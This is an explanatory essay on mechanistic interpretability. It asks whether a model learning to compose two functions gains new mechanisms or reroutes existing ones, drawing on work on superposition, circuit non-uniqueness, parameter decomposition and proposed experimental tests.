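Researchers can call a computation old or new only if they can tell where one component ends and the next begins. In real networks, many computations share the same neurons and weights. If nobody can separate them, "the old g with a new input" and "a new g" might describe the same change.

### How features come to share neurons

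In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

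Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart as seen from the centre, so the dot product of their unit vectors is cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Anything that reads one feature therefore also picks up 31 percent of its neighbour's value. This interference does little harm if the two features rarely occur together, and a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, can remove some of it. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces can fit far more features with little interference.

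Networks can also compute in superposition. The absolute value of a number x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per input. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks could overlap several of these circuits in the same neurons when the inputs were sparse. They suggest that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs a single layer that computes the logical AND of more pairs of features than it has neurons. But *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n output features, although they can store exponentially many.

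A network can store a feature in a form that its other components cannot easily use. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish between features that a network stores linearly and features that a linear readout can recover. If at most k of m features are active at once, about k log(m/k) neurons are enough if the decoder can be nonlinear. But a component such as g has linear input weights, so connecting it to a stored result might require an extra decoding step, which would itself be a computation.

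### One edit with two descriptions

Suppose that component A belongs to f and writes its result along direction a. Component B belongs to g, reads along b and writes along u. All of these vectors have length 1, and a is perpendicular to b. If the residual stream contains A's result with strength x and B's usual input with strength y, B reads

b · (xa + yb) = y,

so it ignores A. Now let training change B's read direction to b + a. B then reads

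(b + a) · (xa + yb) = x + y,

and the two components are connected.

Superposition complicates this. Suppose the stream also contains a feature c with strength z, which has an overlap of 0.3 with a and none with b. B did not respond to c before, but now it reads x + y + 0.3z. Training can cancel the extra term by changing the read direction again, to about b + 1.1a − 0.33c. But c overlaps with other features, so this correction disturbs B's response to those. B has one input weight per stream dimension, so if there are more features than dimensions, its responses to them generally cannot all be set independently. One new connection can therefore require small changes to many other weights, which might give B a threshold that blocks weak inputs or make another neuron detect c and subtract its effect.

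Even without the correction, the edit has two descriptions. In the weight matrix, B starts as ubᵀ and becomes u(b + a)ᵀ, which is the same as

ubᵀ + uaᵀ.

On the first reading, training gave the old component B a new input. On the second, it left B alone and added a component that detects a and writes u. The weights are identical, so no experiment on the trained network could favour one description. (If B applies a ReLU, it applies it to the sum, so the new detector is not fully independent of B. But when a and b never occur together, two separate neurons would give the same output.)

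Both descriptions leave everything after u unchanged, so if later layers use u to double letters, neither description includes a new doubling operation. The descriptions differ only in whether detecting a is treated as a separate computation. If it is, every rerouting counts as a new mechanism, and the distinction is useless. A workable definition therefore has to treat simple format conversion as part of a connection and specify how complicated that conversion can be.

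### The case that there is no fact of the matter

A sceptic can argue that the problem goes well beyond format conversion, because even a tiny network can have many circuits that explain it equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, including "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x".

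The network was small enough for the team to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They found an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 interpretations in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where changing a neuron's state had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

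As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports that larger hidden layers lead to many more equivalent circuits, and that methods that encourage sparsity help only a little.

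The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. A language model also uses the same neurons for thousands of tasks, which may rule out many interpretations that a single-task network allows. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears should show why.

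When researchers compare a model before and after training, they may extract a different one of the possible circuits each time and mistake the difference for a change in the model. They can avoid this by asking whether *any* circuit that computed g before training also takes part in the composition. This question has an answer even if several circuits computed g, although a long list of candidates makes a chance match more likely.

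Shared components are also weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five language models. They then removed each circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on every task. Their specificity gap is

(loss on a task from removing its own circuit) − (average loss on it from removing the other tasks' circuits).

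The table gives results for edge attribution patching and relevance patching, two related methods of scoring the parts of a circuit. "Recurring" is the median share of an example's circuit that also appears in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples.

| Unit | Units per model | Recurring (%) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 234 to 1,188 | 89 and 78 | 0.7 and 5.4 |
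| MLP neurons | 229,376 to 350,208 | 4 and 5 | 29.4 and 26.8 |

When circuits were made up of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLP blocks. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons and probably contributes to the output on nearly every prompt, so sharing one is weak evidence that two circuits work in the same way. Addition was a partial exception. Removing the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks.

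Neuron circuits were much more specific but barely recurred from one example to the next. A researcher comparing them before and after fine-tuning could therefore find large differences that training did not cause. Sparse autoencoder features had much the same problem in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

The choice of scoring method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. With heads and blocks as the units, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.23, while circuits for different tasks found with edge attribution patching had an average overlap of 0.56. An overlap of 0.5 between a model's circuits before and after training would be lower than this average between different tasks.

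### Stating the units in advance

One reply is that the distinction is well defined once we specify how the network is divided into components, just as speed is well defined once we choose a frame of reference. For example, if the components are attention heads and MLP blocks, it can be true or false that training changed only the connections between them. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while nobody has a rule for converting a claim about heads into one about neurons. Even without such a rule, specifying the components removes the apparent contradiction between a study that finds old heads and one that finds new neurons.

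Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic version, in which an explanation only has to predict what the network does and how it responds to interventions. They also consider a stricter requirement, that an explanation account for every part of the network, including the parts outside the proposed circuit. This should exclude many small circuits that happen to reproduce the right outputs.

Another response is to define precisely when two circuits count as the same. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, does not decide whether each edge e is in or out of a circuit, but gives it a score:

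c(e) = average of [loss without e − loss of the whole model].

Two circuits are α-equivalent if the rank correlation between their scores is at least α. Sun applied this definition to addition in Gemma 2 2B, using 64 problem types defined by the number of digits in each operand. At α = 0.4, all 64 types formed one family. At 0.6 there were about five families, and as α approached 1, every type had its own circuit.

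So whether the model has one addition circuit or 64 depends on the threshold, but some thresholds are more informative than others. At 0.6, problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number fell into different families, and swapping the operands sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The grouping seems to reflect something about how the model adds. To apply this to fine-tuning, one could set α from the variation between similar tasks in the original model, then check whether training changed the circuit by more than that.

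The definition has two weaknesses for this purpose. It is not a true equivalence, because circuit 1 can match circuit 2, and circuit 2 can match circuit 3, while the match between 1 and 3 falls below the threshold. It also compares how important the edges are, not what passes along them, so an MLP block could acquire a new operation without much change in how the edges rank. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, point out that the field has no shared formal way to represent what circuits compute, and propose one based on inductive logic.

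Comparing two models also requires units that apply to both. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues train one set of circuit units on pairs of vision models, to extend model diffing from representations to circuits. A similar method could compare a language model before and after it learned to compose skills, but it would have to guard against a known error of crosscoders, which can wrongly identify features as exclusive to one model.

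### Looking for the units in the weights

Heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture supplies them, but training has no obligation to keep one mechanism in each. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore try to find the units in the weights themselves. They treat all the weights of a network as one long vector, θ, and split it into a sum:

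θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Braun and colleagues look for a set of vectors that add up to the network's original weights. They want each vector to be as simple as possible, and the network to need as few of them as possible for any one input. Each vector is a candidate mechanism and can extend over many neurons and layers. For example, the fact that the sky is blue might occupy scattered weights in several layers and still be a single vector. Removing that vector should change nothing on inputs that don't involve the fact. In three toy models, this method recovered the mechanisms they knew to be there, including some in superposition.

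*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version of the method that is more robust and needs less computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) was the first to apply the method to a whole language model, one with four layers and 67 million parameters. It split the model's 24 weight matrices into pieces of the form uvᵀ, each of which reads one direction and writes another. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. In the attention layers, a piece typically extended over several heads, so a comparison that counts heads could treat parts of one mechanism as separate units.

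The method tests which pieces an input needs by removing the others in a sample of combinations that includes the most damaging ones it can find. In the example with A and B, training connected the two by adding about 1.1a to B's read direction and then −0.33c to cancel the interference. When only c is active, these additions contribute 0.33 and −0.33. Removing both is harmless, but removing only one is not, so as separate pieces they would both count as necessary whenever c appears. A single piece that reads along a − 0.3c would not be necessary when only c is active. The method is designed to use few pieces per input, which favors treating the connection and its correction as one unit.

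It also has a rule for choosing between the two descriptions of the edit. The matrices ubᵀ, uaᵀ and u(b + a)ᵀ all have the required form, so B could be one piece or two. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some of their pieces seemed to combine two unrelated computations, and added a penalty to separate them. A piece that is fully necessary at n token positions contributes an amount proportional to

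n · log₂(1 + n).

If a and b each appear at 1,000 positions but never together, the penalty is 2,000 × log₂ 2,001 ≈ 21,900 for a single piece and 2 × 1,000 × log₂ 1,001 ≈ 19,900 for two, so splitting gives the lower penalty. If a and b always appear together, the penalty is about 10,000 for one piece and still 19,900 for two. The number of pieces therefore depends on the data as well as the weights. In the string example, b would be active when the model uses g alone and a when it uses g after f, so the method would probably report a new piece, uaᵀ, even though training only connected f to g. Researchers would still have to check whether the later pieces, which do the doubling, were already there.

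It is also uncertain how well the pieces describe the network. When Bushnaq and colleagues randomly weakened the supposedly unnecessary pieces, the model's predictions fell to about the quality they had after 27 percent of its training. A thorough enough search for harmful combinations destroyed its output altogether, though the team doesn't think a good decomposition should survive every such attack. In an Alignment Forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they nevertheless call the approach more or less ready for larger models. One commenter on the post doubts that transformers are sparse enough for this kind of explanation. In a footnote to the paper, the team concedes that one must first accept that real networks have such "ground truth" mechanisms at all.

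Research on composition may not require decomposing the whole network. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey recover only the pieces that process chosen inputs and leave everything else in one large remainder. Applying this method to a model before and after it learned g(f(x)) could show whether the later model has pieces with no counterpart in the earlier one.

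### Circuits that look alike before and after fine-tuning

Even an accurate list of features may not show what a circuit responds to. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, Bushnaq imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals in only 50 dimensions. The dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness, so "elephant" is both a direction and a combination of attributes. Some circuits read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants, while others read the attributes, perhaps to infer that a furry animal may bother people with allergies.

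No single list of features lets us describe both kinds of circuit with few connections. If the list contains animals, the circuit that reads "size" has up to 1,000 small connections. If it contains attributes, the elephant circuit has 50. Listing both does not solve this, because either set alone accounts for the whole activation. So whether training added one connection or 50 can depend on the list.

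Adam Newgas replied with an example in which fine-tuning teaches the model how many points animals' names score in Scrabble, and the model stores this as another attribute. An old circuit for "afraid of mice" still checks for "grey and big and mammal and …", while new circuits check for the same attributes plus "high-scoring in Scrabble". If an interpretability tool labelled both inputs "elephant", the circuits would appear to share an input even though they respond to different sets of attributes.

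The difference could be very hard to detect. If the old circuit gives equal weight to 50 perpendicular attributes and the new one adds a fifty-first with the same weight, the cosine similarity between their read directions is √(50/51) ≈ 0.99. Yet only the new circuit responds to a high-scoring word with none of the elephant's attributes.

Bushnaq agrees that a tool should not merge the two, but denies that the problem is specific to the imagined model. Fine-tuning an ordinary model might shift its "elephant" direction slightly to reduce interference with new features. Old circuits would still read the original direction, while new ones would read the shifted one. In his view, a good tool should report two related but distinct inputs, and it needs enough precision to detect the difference between the directions, whether or not that difference is meaningful. He recommends finding the circuits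 in the weights first, then inferring the features from what the circuits read and write.

When a study matches features or components across fine-tuning by similarity, a match of 0.99 makes reuse likely but does not establish it. Researchers should also look for inputs on which the versions before and after fine-tuning ought to differ.

### Tests that do not need a perfect decomposition

Several experiments could separate new mechanisms from rerouted ones without first settling what the true units are.

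Researchers could take a model that can do f and g but not g(f(x)), freeze its weights, and insert a small trainable matrix M that carries f's output to the layers where g begins. If training M alone produces the composition, including on new strings, a connection is sufficient. M should be linear and low-rank, so that it can convert formats but has little capacity to compute g itself. To check this, the researchers could train the same kind of matrix in a model that never learned g, where it should fail.

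In the closest existing result, Fu and colleagues changed the form of the bridge between passes of their looped model, keeping every weight fixed, and the model then answered nearly all of its two-step questions. Success in this test would show that a connection can work, but not that ordinary training creates one. The test could fail for several reasons, such as the layers for g coming before f has finished, or f's result being in a form that no linear map can extract.

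**Measure how short a description of the change can be.** Braun and colleagues base their method on the principle that the best account of a network's mechanisms is the shortest one. The same idea applies to a change in the network. The useful quantity is how much the old model shortens the description:

saving = L(change) − L(change, given the old model),

where L is the length in bits. Length alone is not enough, because the formula for a reversed and doubled string is new but very short. It has a small saving, since nothing in the old f or g helps to state it. A connection has a large one, because describing the composition without the old model would mean describing f and g as well. (L(change) must therefore cover everything the composition uses, not only the weights that differ.)

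No general procedure can find the shortest description of a weight change, but researchers can find an upper limit on its length by reducing the change's rank and precision until the composition starts to fail. This limit depends on the coding scheme, as in Bushnaq's animals example, so researchers should apply the same scheme to an update that teaches the model an entirely new function and compare the two limits.

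Researchers can test whether a composition uses the existing components for g by damaging them. Suppose f is right 90 percent of the time and g 95 percent, so the composition should succeed about 86 percent of the time if errors are independent. Damage that lowers g's accuracy to 40 percent should then lower the composition's accuracy to about 36 percent if it uses those components. If the composition's accuracy stays near 86 percent, the model has another way to compute it.

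Li and Subramani's results show why this needs a control. Removing whole MLP blocks may harm everything the model does, so researchers should also do equal damage to an unrelated function, such as vowel removal, and check that the composition still works. It is even safer to alter g's output in a recognisable way instead of removing g, as in the test proposed for the grammar model's macros.

Backup routes can also mislead experiments. In Pythia 1B, Xu found that removing heads that attend to the recipient's name made the model 7 percentage points better at naming the recipient. Removing heads that attend to the giver's name made it 33 points worse. Removing both groups made it 53 points worse, and the model became more likely to name the giver than the recipient. An experiment that removed only the first group would have missed its role.

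Researchers could also run a variant of this test without locating g. They would retrain the finished model on single-function examples in which g triples letters, then ask for g(f("abc")). The answer "cccbbbaaa" would suggest that the composition uses the same g. The answer "ccbbaa" would be less informative, since the retraining might have affected only prompts that ask for g alone.

The table shows what to expect from the last two tests for each way of composing f and g.

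| How the model composes | Does the old model shorten the description? | Composition after damage to the old g |
|---|---|---|
| Connection from f to the existing g | Yes | Fails about as often as g |
| Second copy of g in later layers | Yes | Mostly survives |
| Direct mapping from x to g(f(x)) | Little | Survives |
| Intermediate written as text | Yes | Fails about as often as g |

The tests give different answers about whether the second copy is new. In the example with 1,000 people and 17 relations, storing all the facts again takes about 170,000 bits. Given the old model, the copy can be described far more briefly as "repeat these facts in the upper layers", even with the details of the new format included. By that standard the copy is hardly new, yet it keeps working when the original fails. Whether to call it a new mechanism depends on whether "new" refers to the information or to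 the machinery that uses it, and researchers making claims about composition should specify which they mean.
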